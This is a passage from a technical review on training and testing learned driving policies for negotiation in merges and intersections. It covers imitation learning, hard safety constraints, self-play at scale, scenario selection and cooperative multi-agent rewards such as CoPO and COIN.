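### Copying people accumulates errors

*Imitation learning*, called behaviour cloning in its simplest form, is one alternative to trial and error. The policy learns from recordings to choose the action that a human driver chose in the same state, so training requires no reward or crashes.

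Human drivers don't always do the same thing in the same situation. If half of them accelerate ahead of a neighbouring car and the other half drop behind it, a policy trained to minimize its average squared error will average the two actions and stay alongside the car, which may be something none of the drivers did.

Small errors also add up. A policy that is one centimetre off at each decision, always to the same side, is 2.5 metres off after 250 decisions, which is most of the width of a lane. In practice it can be worse, because the errors tend to grow. Once the car has drifted, it is in a position that human drivers seldom get into, so the recordings contain little about how to recover. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, call this mismatch between the recordings and the car's situation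 *covariate shift*. Their survey adds that expert data are typically missing for rare edge cases, which matter most for safety. People avoid near-crashes, so even a large set of recordings has few examples of how to get out of one.

The usual correction is *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation). The learner drives, an expert labels the states the learner reached with the actions it should have taken there, and the learner trains on those labels. This teaches recovery, but an expert has to keep labeling new states, which Rahmani and colleagues consider expensive and hard to scale.

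### Learned desires and a planner that is not learned

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that no numerical trick would solve the problem of rare crashes, and took safety out of the learned part of their policy entirely. The learned part maps the situation to a set of *desires*, and a conventional planner then turns these into a path, subject to hard constraints.

For the double merge, the desires are:

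- a target speed;
- a lateral position, in half-lane steps, so that 2 means the centre of lane 2 and 2.5 the line between lanes 2 and 3;
- a label for each other car: *give way* to it, *take way* from it, or keep an *offset* from it.

The planner looks one second ahead, considering paths of ten points spaced a tenth of a second apart. It penalizes each path for missing the target speed, being away from the desired position and disregarding the labels. If the path crosses the predicted path of a car labelled "give way", the learner's car should reach the crossing point at least half a second after the other car. If the other car gets there after 0.2 seconds and the learner's car after 0.5, the path is 0.2 seconds short of the margin and its penalty rises. Arriving at 0.7 seconds or later adds no penalty. For "take way" the order is reversed, and for "offset" the paths shouldn't cross at all.

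The half-second margin is a soft constraint, which the planner can trade against speed or position. The hard constraints require the car to stay on the roadway and not come close to where another car is predicted to be at about the same time.

That leaves the learner with a great many possible desires. With ten other cars there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways to label them, and seven lateral positions bring the total to more than 400,000 before speed is counted. The *options graph* breaks this choice into a series of small ones, each with its own learned policy:

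1. Is the car already in the merge area, or still preparing for it?
2. Should it change lanes or stay?
3. If it should change lanes, can it go now, should it push by driving on the lane marking, or should it stay in its lane for the moment?
4. Should it keep its speed, accelerate or slow down?
5. For each other car in turn, which label applies?

The graph also reduces the number of decisions the car makes before it gets a reward. Once the car has decided to change lanes and go, two or three seconds are enough to judge whether it labelled the other cars well, so the reward comes after 20 to 30 decisions instead of 250. The car chooses between changing lanes and staying throughout the approach, but it can do so once a second instead of ten times, which takes about 25 decisions.

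Training began with imitation of human drivers. Recordings of them show the final manoeuvre but not the choices in the graph that led to it. Some of these choices can be inferred afterwards, since a driver who ended up behind another car evidently gave way to it. For the rest, training favoured whatever choices made the driver's actual path most likely. Self-play then refined the result.

The double merge experiment was only a demonstration. It came with videos but no comparative numbers, so it doesn't show how much the desires, the constraints or the graph contributed, or how often the cars crashed or failed to merge.

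### What the hard constraints guarantee

The split does not guarantee safety, because the constraints apply to the *predicted* paths of other cars. A path can satisfy every constraint and still end in a crash if another car does something else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say the split makes it possible to "always ensure functional safety".

The constraints guarantee only that the car won't plan to hit anything within the next second, given its predictions of what others will do. In a double merge, the neighbouring vehicle may be only a metre away. If it drifts sideways at one metre per second and the prediction missed this, the gap closes within that second. Frequent replanning helps by soon correcting the prediction, but by then it may be too late to stop. Even if the predictions for that second are perfect, a conflict-free path can lead to a position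 from which every continuation is bad, because firm braking from 16 metres per second takes about four seconds and 32 metres.

A designer can require larger distances to allow for prediction errors, but this leads back to the freezing robot problem, because in dense traffic there may be no path that keeps those distances. The planner needs a rule for that case. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) adjusts the distances instead of fixing them. Its merging car has minimum values for quantities such as the gap ahead and the time to a collision. The car tightens these limits when conditions shift, for instance towards denser or more aggressive traffic, and takes a conservative action when it can't stay within them.

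Constraints of this kind also don't get the car across, since a car that stops just before the split and waits there satisfies all of them. A low crash rate on a benchmark may therefore be due to the safety layer rather than what the policy has learned, so the test is worth running both with and without that layer.

The split between planning and safety checks is still in use. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes a planner that generates several candidate paths and a separate safety layer that checks them for collisions before the truck commits to one.

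### More simulation, or help from an expert

Much of the recent work relies on scale instead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues train their cars by self-play in Gigaflow for about a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km of driving, without an options graph, hard constraints or human recordings. At their stated cost of under $5 per million km, this training costs less than $8,000.

In one diagnostic test, an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one. The table shows how the cars did at different stages of training.

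| Steps of training | Behaviour at the obstruction |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | Merging appears, but cars from the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Cars from the left lane sometimes get through |
| 100 billion | All cars get through reliably |

A harder test includes unprotected left turns and road closures that force three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights. The cars became reliable in this test only after a trillion steps. A researcher who stopped at 10 billion steps might have concluded that self-play can't teach these manoeuvres.

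Most of this driving is uneventful, and the policy learns little from it. Training therefore discards about 80% of the samples, those whose outcomes were close to what the system predicted. This more than doubles the training speed and concentrates learning on the rare moments when an action made a difference. The simulator also makes trouble more common. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason, so a car can't rely on the others to drive sensibly.

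Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach with less training. One of their models trained on 57 years of simulated driving and another on 630, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow, and both scored well below it. In one type of failure, the car pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the stand-off. In another, the car avoided the penalty for crossing a red stop line by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. More training alone might not fix this, because the reward as written permits it.

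Training budget probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The models compared with Gigaflow's were about a tenth the size and had trained on a different map. The model with 57 years of experience also completed more of its routes and hit fewer vehicles than the one with 630 years, though it used a different kind of network.

Training at scale is harder when the policy works from camera images, because each step takes much more computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) uses a form of DAgger in which the expert is a program. A small teacher first learns to drive by reinforcement learning, using the exact positions of everything around it. A larger student that sees only images then drives every car in the scene, and the teacher shows what it would have done from each state the student reaches. The student learns to recover from its own mistakes, and no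 human has to label anything. The teacher still faces the difficulties of learning by trial and error.

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) let a rule-based driver help the learner at intersections without signals, but only during training. The rule-based driver takes over for up to five steps when the learner's internal estimates disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar situation, or when the bad outcomes of its intended action vary widely. The learner then has to drive without help for a while.

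With advice available for half of the training, the success rate rose from 0.67 to 0.74 in fairly dense traffic and from 0.55 to 0.61 in the densest traffic. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are suggestive at best. Advice for a single step at a time made almost no difference in the lighter traffic, perhaps because one step shows too little of a manoeuvre. When advice was available for 75% of the training, the success rates were 0.64 and 0.47, lower than with no advice. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to excessive reliance on the expert. They also tried a safety rule, separate from the learned policy, that brakes the car to a stop whenever the policy's uncertainty is unusually high. With that rule, the success rate in the lighter traffic reached 0.76.

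## Choosing the scenarios

In the intersection experiment by Abouelazm and colleagues, the densest traffic lowered the success rate by almost twice as much as expert advice raised it. The choice of scenarios can therefore affect a score more than the choice of algorithm. A designer can build scenarios by hand, select them from recordings of real traffic, or generate them to be difficult.

### Scenes built by hand

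The designer of a hand-built scene controls the conflict and can recreate it in every episode. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) includes five maps on which learned policies drive every car. The unprotected four-way intersection starts with 30 vehicles, the roundabout and tollgate with 40 each, the parking lot with 10, and a bottleneck that forces vehicles to yield to one another with 20. With this many cars, encounters overlap, and it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure.

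*CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents InterDrive, a set of 92 tasks that uses fewer cars but puts them in conflict with each other. Each task has 2 to 8 vehicles under test, and their routes largely overlap. The ten task types are modelled on a US road-safety agency's list of situations that precede crashes. Four types cross an intersection, four merge into one lane, and in the remaining two, cars driving side by side have to cross each other's paths. Those last two types come closest to a double merge, and they were the hardest. The best system, whose cars could negotiate with each other in words, completed only half of these tasks without a fault, compared with 72% of the intersection tasks and 92% of the merges. In some runs with another system, two cars stopped close together and stayed there, each yielding to the other.

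The 2022 Driving SMARTS contest used the simulator by Zhou and colleagues but not its three original missions. *Driving SMARTS Competition at NeurIPS 2022* (Rasouli, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) ranks the tasks from highway cruising up to turns at an intersection without signals. The SMARTS documentation for that year lists unprotected left turns at a crossing and at a T-junction, as well as a merge from an on-ramp. In one version of the merge, the policy also drives a car on the highway that has to make room. The list has no double merge and no lane shared with oncoming traffic. According to the SMARTS documentation, the organisers split the tasks into two sets in 2023, one with cruising, overtaking and being cut off, and the other with turns. If a scene has several ego vehicles, copies of the same policy drive them all.

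Bench2Drive, a widely used test for driving systems, has 44 types of scene with five short routes each. *BLUE* (2026) lists the five skills the benchmark groups these types into: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. The routes include highway merges and unprotected turns, and on some overtaking routes an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-way road, so the car has to use the oncoming lane. The overall score also covers pedestrians, traffic lights and much else, so the scores by type are more useful for studying negotiation. But with only five routes per type, one failure lowers a type's score by 20 percentage points.

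A crossing that seems to require negotiation with other drivers may already offer a gap long enough to take. *A Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Autonomous Driving in Intersection Scenarios* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) has five scenarios at a crossing without signals, each pairing a left turn, a right turn or a straight crossing with one steady stream of conflicting cars. The stream's speed varies from 10 to 40 km/h and the distance between its cars from 16 to 50 metres, both in steps of two, which gives $16 \times 18 = 288$ settings per scenario. A 16-metre gap at 40 km/h lasts 1.4 seconds, while a 50-metre gap at 10 km/h lasts 18. With the 4-second critical gap that Troutbeck and Brilon use as an example, 184 of the 288 settings (64%) offer a gap that a driver would take without negotiating.

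In the other 104 settings, every gap is too short, and waiting longer doesn't help because all gaps in a stream are equal. The ego vehicle has to push in and rely on the other cars' emergency brakes. So most scenes in the grid either need no negotiation or can be passed only by pushing in.

### Scenes selected from recordings

Recordings contain road layouts and driving habits that a designer wouldn't think of, but most recorded driving is uneventful. The standard test set Val14 has 1,118 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city driving. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, 2026) report that a rule-based planner scores 92 out of 100 on it by following its lane and checking for collisions. The same planner scores 42 on interPlan, which adds 80 difficult, hand-designed scenes to the same framework.

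Selection can raise the share of difficult scenes. Test14-Hard, another nuPlan set, keeps the 20 scenes of each type on which this same rule-based planner did worst. The set therefore favours any planner with different weaknesses. Cornelisse and colleagues selected scenes without relying on a planner. Out of 10,000 Waymo recordings, they kept the 200 in which the recorded car's path crossed the paths of others most often.

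Distelzweig and colleagues use a more detailed score to select their Interactive1k set, the 1,000 most interactive scenes from Waymo's validation recordings:

$$S = \lambda\,(w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_6 m_6)$$

The scene gets a mark $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of six aspects, and $w_i$ is the weight of that aspect. The mark rises in proportion to the measured value and reaches 1, or full marks, at a set threshold. The multiplier $\lambda$ is 1 if the car has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal and 0.5 otherwise. The six aspects are:

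- **Crossing paths.** The number of other road users whose recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's path.
- **Braking and accelerating near others.** The sum of the ego vehicle's changes in acceleration, each divided by the distance to the nearest road user. The same change counts five times as much at 4 metres as at 20.
- **Steering near others.** The same calculation for changes in steering.
- **Near-collisions.** The number of time steps, each a tenth of a second, in which the ego vehicle would hit an approaching road user within 3 seconds if both kept their speed.
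- **Crowding.** The number of road users within 40 metres at the start.
- **Distance to the goal.** Longer drives score higher because they need more planning.

Distelzweig and colleagues set the thresholds so that between 10% and 25% of scenes get the maximum score on each aspect. They drop scenes with fewer than three road users or with a goal less than 10 metres away.

The table applies their weights and thresholds to two invented scenes. In the first, a car turns left through a gap in oncoming traffic. In the second, a car turns left on a green arrow, just after four cars have crossed the junction from the side.

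| Aspect | Weight | Full marks at | Gap in traffic | Points | Green arrow | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 0.30 | 4 | 2 | 0.150 | 4 | 0.300 |
| Braking near others | 0.15 | 60 | 30 | 0.075 | 30 | 0.075 |
| Steering near others | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Near-collision steps | 0.20 | 60 | 15 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Road users nearby | 0.10 | 10 | 8 | 0.080 | 10 | 0.100 |
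| Metres to the goal | 0.10 | 100 | 60 | 0.060 | 100 | 0.100 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | | **0.49** | | **0.65** |

The turn on the green arrow wins, although nobody there had to negotiate anything. Two paths count as crossing even if the cars passed the spot several seconds apart. Adding a time limit, such as both cars reaching the crossing point within three seconds of each other, would remove most such cases. (The simulator doesn't yet include traffic lights, so the recorded green arrow disappears in the test. The car may then have to negotiate after all, but in a situation that no driver in the recording faced.)

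The multiplier penalizes narrow streets. A car that squeezes past parked vans and continues straight neither turns nor changes lanes, so its scene can't score above 0.5. The rule by Cornelisse and colleagues has a similar problem when they use its optional filter for shallow crossing angles, which removes nearly parallel paths, such as those of cars meeting in a double merge or on a narrow street. If the goal is where the recorded car ended up, the 10-metre minimum also excludes drivers who spent the whole recording waiting for a gap.

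The score is still a good way to find busy scenes. Every planner that Distelzweig and colleagues tried did worse on the selected scenes than on 1,000 random ones. A designer who wants a particular kind of negotiation can sort through the selected scenes by hand.

### Scenes generated to be difficult

Crashes are rare in real traffic, but designers can create as many as they like in simulation. They usually do this by training another car to make the ego vehicle crash. But the easiest way to cause a crash may be a move nobody could avoid, such as swerving into the ego vehicle's lane two metres ahead of it.

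Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, look for crashes that were physically avoidable but that the driving system failed to avoid. They train the adversary with two signals. One is a learned estimate of how close the ego vehicle is to a crash. The other, $\sigma$, measures whether braking and steering could still prevent it, and the method computes it roughly as follows:

1. Work out how much distance the two cars need if they brake as hard as they physically can, with no reaction time. Two cars approaching head-on at 16 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared need 16 metres each, so 32 metres together.
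2. Compare this with the actual distance between them, both along the road and across it.
3. Give credit for how far the cars could move sideways before they collide.
4. Combine what is still missing into one number. A negative $\sigma$ means that the crash can no longer be avoided.

When a crash is about to become unavoidable, the training update optimizes only for making it avoidable again, and no longer for causing it.

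The definition of "avoidable" is generous because it ignores reaction time. A driver who takes half a second to react covers another 8 metres at that speed. For oncoming cars, the calculation also assumes that both brake, but an adversary trained to cause a crash has no incentive to brake. A positive $\sigma$ in a head-on encounter therefore shows that the two cars could have avoided the crash together, but the ego vehicle might not have been able to alone.

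*CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary recordings into scenes where two vehicles are on a collision course and, for each one, supplies a manoeuvre that avoids the collision. If that manoeuvre works while the other vehicle keeps to its course, the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash on its own.

The difficulty of a generated scene also depends on the driving agent. In ScenePilot's unprotected left turns, three simple learned policies crashed in 89% of runs on average, compared with 64% to 75% in scenes from seven earlier generators. The 89% rate reflects the limits of those policies more than the difficulty of left turns. They receive only four numbers as input, and their only information about other traffic is whether there is a vehicle in front. Ruan and colleagues also generated 100 left turns against the built-in autopilot of the simulator CARLA and ran other systems through them.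 The autopilot crashed in 11%, two more capable systems in 15% and 16%, and the three simple policies in 57% to 88%.

Generated scenes are also poorly suited to testing negotiation. In the game of Chicken, signalling an intention to go can work because each driver would rather yield than crash. A car trained to cause crashes will not yield to avoid one, so the tested agent cannot negotiate with it. Generated scenes are good for testing evasive driving, and they suit a separate safety test better than the main score.

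### Checking that a scene needs interaction

Whatever its origin, a scene tests negotiation only if a car can't get through without it. Two deliberately simple policies can check this, one that ignores other cars and one that always waits for them. The following procedure is a proposal rather than an established standard:

1. Run the scene with a car that follows its route at normal speed and brakes for nobody.
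2. Run it with a car that stops before the point of conflict and enters only when nobody would have to slow down for it.
3. Run each car ten times, with the same background traffic and time limit as in the real test, and count the runs in which it arrives without a crash.
4. Discard the scene if either car arrives in at least half of its runs.
5. Keep a remaining scene only if some other driver, such as a person at the controls or a good planner, can complete it.

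With ten runs, this has a more than 99% chance of removing a scene that one of the cars would pass 80% of the time, and about a 3% chance of removing a scene because of a car that would pass it only 20% of the time. The last step matters because both simple cars fail an impossible scene, which would otherwise look like an excellent test.

Parts of this procedure are already in use. Kumar screened the language-model test in a similar way, but judged whole situations rather than single scenes. *ScenarioCharacterization* (2026) makes one road user in a recording continue at constant speed and measures how much more critical the scene becomes. If little changes, that road user probably wasn't reacting to anyone. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) runs planners with learned predictions of other vehicles, with perfect predictions, and with none, which shows how much anticipating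 those vehicles improves a planner's benchmark score.

Elsayed, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested the scenarios in *ULTRA*, a benchmark of unprotected left turns, by running 1,000 random scenes at each of three traffic densities. They required more than 90% of the left-turning cars, driven by a hand-written policy, to get through within 1,200 time steps. They also measured interaction by counting the vehicles that stopped at least once, but this count includes cars stuck in a jam, where there is nothing to decide.

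ULTRA guarantees that its scenes are solvable, but if the hand-written driver got through mostly by waiting for a natural gap, many of them would fail the second check. They would still be useful for testing whether a policy can judge a gap, but they belong in a separate group. A tighter time limit can turn some of them into negotiations, because the policy can no longer wait for the traffic to end.

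The benchmark's treatment of slow driving matters for the same reason. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two ways of scoring Bench2Drive. One multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly, while the other reports speed separately and allows more time. A car that waits for all the traffic to pass and is penalized twice for slowness gets 49 points under the first method and 100 under the second.

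The check results hold only for the traffic used. A car that never brakes for others may arrive safely if the simulated drivers always give way, but crash in the same scene if they don't. In SMARTS's two-way mission it would usually arrive, since each direction has its own lane. With recorded traffic that can't react, both simple cars may fail even though no negotiation is possible. In the 2022 contest, 57 of the 128 scenes replayed recorded traffic this way. The checks also miss some shortcuts. If the right moment to go is always three seconds after the start, a policy can pass by waiting three seconds regardless of the traffic.

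### Varying the scenes and holding some back

A policy can't rely on counting if the scene changes between episodes. ULTRA varies the road layout, the density of traffic, and the mix of cars, buses and trucks. Each layout is a T-junction or a crossing with two to six lanes and one of three speed limits, which makes 30 types. MetaDrive assembles new maps from blocks such as ramps, roundabouts and intersections. It adds random blocks one at a time, checks that each new block doesn't overlap the existing roads, and removes earlier blocks if it can't find one that fits.

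More traffic doesn't always mean more negotiation. When Ruan and colleagues added 50 ordinary vehicles to their left-turn scenarios, the crash rate rose only from 89% to 91%, because most of the difficulty still came from the one adversary. Density matters more at an ordinary junction because it determines how often a usable gap appears.

Starting positions need the most care. Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car both travel at 10 metres per second and would reach the same point after 40 metres. If the oncoming car starts 30 metres further back, it arrives three seconds later, and the ego vehicle has already gone. Randomizing starting positions freely may produce a set of scenarios in which most cars never meet. One of MetaDrive's traffic modes prevents this by keeping the other vehicles still until the ego vehicle enters a trigger zone. This guarantees an encounter, but the timing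 is always similar. Varying the delay after the trigger, and running the two check policies on each variant, would keep both the conflict and the uncertainty.

Some scenes should stay out of training. When Li and colleagues trained a policy on a single generated map, it succeeded far less often on unseen maps than on the training map, and the gap shrank as they added training maps. But adding generated maps did not improve its success on real Waymo scenes. A policy can therefore do well on held-out scenes from the generator it trained on and still fail on scenes from other sources.

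The stricter splits change a specific feature of the scenes between training and testing. In one of ULTRA's tasks, the policy trains on T-junctions and is tested on crossings. In another, 61% of training scenes have light traffic and 3% have heavy traffic, and the test reverses these shares. Ruan and colleagues trained a policy on generated scenes from eight routes of each type and tested it on the other two. Its crash rate fell from 85% to 7%, and from 85% to 7.5% for the unprotected left turn. This is evidence that the learning carries over to new roads, though the types of encounter were the same.

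Elsayed and colleagues define better generalization as a smaller drop in score from training to test. A policy that never completes a turn in either setting has no drop, so by this definition it generalizes perfectly. Readers therefore need the test score as well as the drop.

Bench2Drive contains less unseen material than its size suggests. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that systems are trained and tested in the same simulated towns, which makes the test more like driving in a mapped service area than in an unknown city. Fail2Drive, another benchmark for the same simulator, compares 100 standard routes with 100 rare and difficult ones.

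### Single scenes and whole routes

Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 metres long and contain one scene each. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) contrasts them with two sets of longer routes. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 1.5 km, with simpler encounters. CARLA's official validation set has 20 routes averaging 12.4 km, with 36 types of scene spread along them. One pass through Bench2Drive covers about 33 km, and one pass through the validation routes covers about 248 km.

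Short scenes take less compute to run, give every type of scene equal weight and make it easy to see what went wrong. On a long route, one failure can hide the rest. A car that handles each scene correctly 95% of the time gets through 20 in a row in only 36% of drives, and the score for the drive doesn't show whether it failed at the merges or the left turns. But only a long route shows how one decision affects the next, for example when a car that let every other car in at the first merge reaches its exit in the wrong lane.

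Short scenes are the better starting point for testing negotiation, if they begin early enough. At 16 metres per second, a 150-metre route lasts about nine seconds. In the double merge by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the car found out which side it had to reach when it was 300 metres from a 100-metre merge area. A 150-metre route that included the whole merge area would start only 50 metres before it, by which point a good driver would already have adjusted speed and picked a gap.

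## Choosing which vehicles learn and what they share

A scene sets the roads and starting positions, but the designer must still choose what controls each car. In a double merge with ten vehicles, the designer can train one vehicle or all ten. The cars may share information during training, while driving, or not at all.

Test results can reverse depending on whether one car or every car runs the learned policy. If every car always goes when it comes from the left-hand road and always yields when it comes from the right-hand one, cars from opposite sides never compete for the same gap, and the policy looks perfect. A single car with that policy among human drivers will push in from the left even when the driver next to it doesn't give way. Conversely, a policy that always yields may get through among human drivers who sometimes leave it a gap, but deadlock with a copy of itself.

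### Four ways to set up training

The simplest arrangement has one learner among drivers with fixed behaviour. It represents a single robotaxi among human drivers, to the extent that the fixed drivers behave like humans. The other drivers' policies don't change during training, so the moving target problem disappears, but the learner may come to rely on habits specific to those drivers.

Several cars can also learn independently, each from its own observations and rewards, while treating the others as part of the environment. Researchers commonly give all the learners the same network, so the cars share one driving policy. Zhou and colleagues list two alternatives in SMARTS: a separate network for each car, or one for each group of cars. To represent two competing companies' cars meeting on the road, a designer should use one network per company.

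In the third arrangement, called *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the cars share information during training, but each then drives on its own observations. During training, the simulator can provide every car's position, action and reward. This information usually goes to a *critic*, a network that estimates future rewards and helps to improve the policy. The critic is not needed after training. This arrangement suits a company's fleet whose cars have trained together but cannot communicate on the road.

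Finally, some tests let cars communicate while they drive, with each other or through a roadside transmitter. These tests represent connected vehicles, and their scores depend on equipment that a lone robotaxi can't rely on, since the people around it don't broadcast their plans.

Zhou and colleagues also rank driving systems by how the cars learn, using six "M-levels" modelled on the levels of driving automation. The table applies the M-levels to the double merge.

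| Level | How the cars learn | In the double merge |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | They follow fixed rules and don't learn | A car merges the same way every time, until an engineer changes the rules |
| M1 | A car learns without coordinating with other learners | It picks up how others tend to react to its moves |
| M2 | Cars learn separately, but model one another | It judges from a neighbour's last few seconds of driving whether that car will yield |
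| M3 | Cars exchange information in training and drive separately | It has learned to expect that some cars will leave a gap |
| M4 | Cars in one place learn towards a shared equilibrium | The two streams weave through each other without much trouble |
| M5 | Cars learn the effects of their actions on traffic as a whole | It doesn't force its way over if that would cause a jam on the highway |

A single learning vehicle is at level M1. Vehicles that learn independently are also at M1, or at M2 if they model one another. Shared training starts at M3. Communication while driving does not have its own level.

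A higher level doesn't make a car safer among unfamiliar drivers. At M4, for instance, the cars reach an equilibrium, but the two-driver game has three equilibria, and people may be playing a different one. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is a recent example of this equilibrium-seeking approach. Nine cars in a forced highway merge share one policy network: the car on the ramp, four ahead of it in the target lane and four behind. Each car's input includes a marker for its lane and an index number within the group. These visible differences, which two identical drivers in the game of Chicken lack, let the network give the cars different roles, but cars on a real road have no such index numbers.

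### An angle between selfish and considerate

If each car maximises only its own reward, the cars tend to become aggressive and block one another. If they all maximise the total, some may sacrifice themselves for the group, which real drivers don't do. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, looked for a balance between the two. Their method, *CoPO*, uses the angle from social value orientation, but replaces the other driver's reward with an average over the neighbourhood:

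$$r^C = \cos(\phi)\, r + \sin(\phi)\, r^N$$

Here $r$ is the car's own reward and $r^N$ is the average reward of the cars within 10 metres. At 0° a car optimises only its own reward, and at 90° it optimises only the average reward of its neighbours.

Take a car at an intersection that gains 3 metres of progress by pushing in instead of yielding. It has three neighbours, one of which must brake and loses 6 metres. If reward is measured in metres, the neighbourhood average falls by 2, so pushing in changes the mixed reward by

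$$3\cos(\phi) - 2\sin(\phi).$$

This is +3 at 0°, about +0.7 at 45° and about −0.2 at 60°. The car starts to prefer yielding at 56°, where the tangent of the angle is 1.5. At 45° it still pushes in, although the four cars lose 3 metres in total, because averaging gives the three neighbours together the weight of one car. If all three had to brake and lost 6 metres each, the car would yield from 27° upwards.

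No single angle is obviously right, so CoPO learns it during training:

1. Each new car gets its own angle, drawn from a normal distribution that starts with a mean of 0°.
2. The cars drive, and training updates their shared policy to increase the mixed reward.
3. The method calculates how slightly different angles would have changed that update, and whether the changed policy would have earned a higher average reward across *all* cars in the scene.
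4. It shifts the mean and the spread of the distribution accordingly, and the cycle starts again.

Step 3 is an application of the chain rule. If $\Phi$ stands for the mean and spread, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ for the updated policy and $J^G$ for the reward averaged over all cars, then

$$\nabla_\Phi J^G = \nabla_{\theta_{\text{new}}} J^G \cdot \nabla_\Phi\, \theta_{\text{new}}.$$

The first factor measures how the group's reward changes with the policy, and the second measures how the policy changes with the angles. At 0°, a small increase in the angle adds only the neighbours' part to the update, so the mean angle rises from 0° if the change that helps a car's neighbours also helps the whole group. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the mean rose gradually, at a different rate on each map, while the spread of the angles shrank.

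*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises models that describe a driver by one such number. An angle fixes only the ratio between the two weights, so it can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a great deal about their own safety, from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's. The paper also objects that drivers can't observe where others want to go, so they can't value each other's progress. This objection matters less for CoPO, which needs the neighbours' rewards only in training, when the simulator can supply them.

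### Results at the four-way intersection

Peng and colleagues tested the method on MetaDrive's five multi-agent maps. They considered the unprotected intersection with 30 vehicles the hardest. The table gives the share of cars on that map that reached their destination, averaged over eight training runs with different random seeds.

| What each car maximises | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its own reward | 60.5% |
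| Its own reward, with fewer cars early in training | 62.0% |
| Its own reward, with a critic that sees nearby cars | 67.7% |
| Its neighbours' reward only | 66.8% |
| A mix, with angles fixed around 0° | 70.2% |
| A mix, with learned angles (CoPO) | 79.0% |
| The average reward of all cars | 0.0% |

The selfish cars mostly rushed into the middle of the junction and got stuck or crashed. CoPO's cars yielded and queued, and on some maps they reversed to make room, though they also sometimes cut in.

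The critic in the third row is a *mean-field* critic, which receives the average state of the nearby cars. It helped at this intersection but lowered the success rate on the other four maps. Peng and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable because a car's neighbours keep changing. CoPO's critics receive only the car's own observations, so the cars share their rewards in training but not their observations.

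Learning the angle accounts for only part of CoPO's lead. Cars with angles scattered around 0° were nearly selfish on average, but at the intersection they did almost ten points better than fully selfish ones. At the tollgate, the same variant did 22 points worse than selfish cars. The learned angles did best on all five maps, which is better evidence for them than the intersection result alone.

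Cars rewarded only for their neighbours' progress did tolerably well at the intersection but failed in the parking lot, where 6% succeeded. This reward gives a car little incentive to reach its own parking space.

In the last row, where each car is trained to maximise the average reward, no car reached its destination on any of the five maps. But Peng and colleagues prove that the total reward would be as high as possible if every car succeeded in maximising the average. They explain the failure by saying that a car can hardly detect how its own behaviour affects the average.

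Suppose 30 cars are trained on their average reward, and their individual rewards vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. A good decision that raises a car's own reward by 1 raises the average by only 1/30, while the noise shrinks only to $\sigma/\sqrt{30}$. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, and the car needs roughly 30 times as much experience to detect the decision's effect. An untrained car also has to learn to steer and stay on the road from this weak signal.

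Each method trained for about a million simulated steps, which is roughly 2,000 hours of driving, or about three months, if each car's time counts separately. Gigaflow's cars drove for 9,500 years. The table therefore compares how much the methods learn from little experience, and a method that trails after three months might catch up with more training.

### COIN and other results on the same map

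*COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.8% at the same intersection with 30 vehicles, again over eight training runs, so CoPO's 79% is no longer the best result. Only 3.9% of cars collided with another, compared with 16.4% for CoPO.

They also reran the older methods using the CoPO team's published code and settings. Independent learners reached 70.0% and CoPO 75.2%, so the gap shrank from 18.5 points in 2021 to about five. Anyone who cites CoPO as proof that considerate rewards work should give both figures.

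COIN brings back the reward that failed in 2021. Each car maximises the sum of its own reward and the average reward of all cars, with a separate critic for each part:

$$Q^I(o_i, a_i) + \big[\,Q^G(s, \mathbf{a}) - V^b(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\big]$$

$Q^I$ estimates car $i$'s own future reward from its observation $o_i$ and its action $a_i$. $Q^G$ estimates the future average reward from the state $s$ of the scene and the actions $\mathbf{a}$ of all the cars. $V^b$ estimates the same average from the state and the other cars' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$, without car $i$'s action. If $V^b$ is 10.0 and $Q^G$ is 10.2 when car $i$ yields, yielding gets a credit of 0.2.

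This avoids the 2021 failure in two ways. The car learns to drive from its own reward, whatever the others do. The global critic also takes the other 29 cars' actions as input, so it can separate their effect on the average from the car's own.

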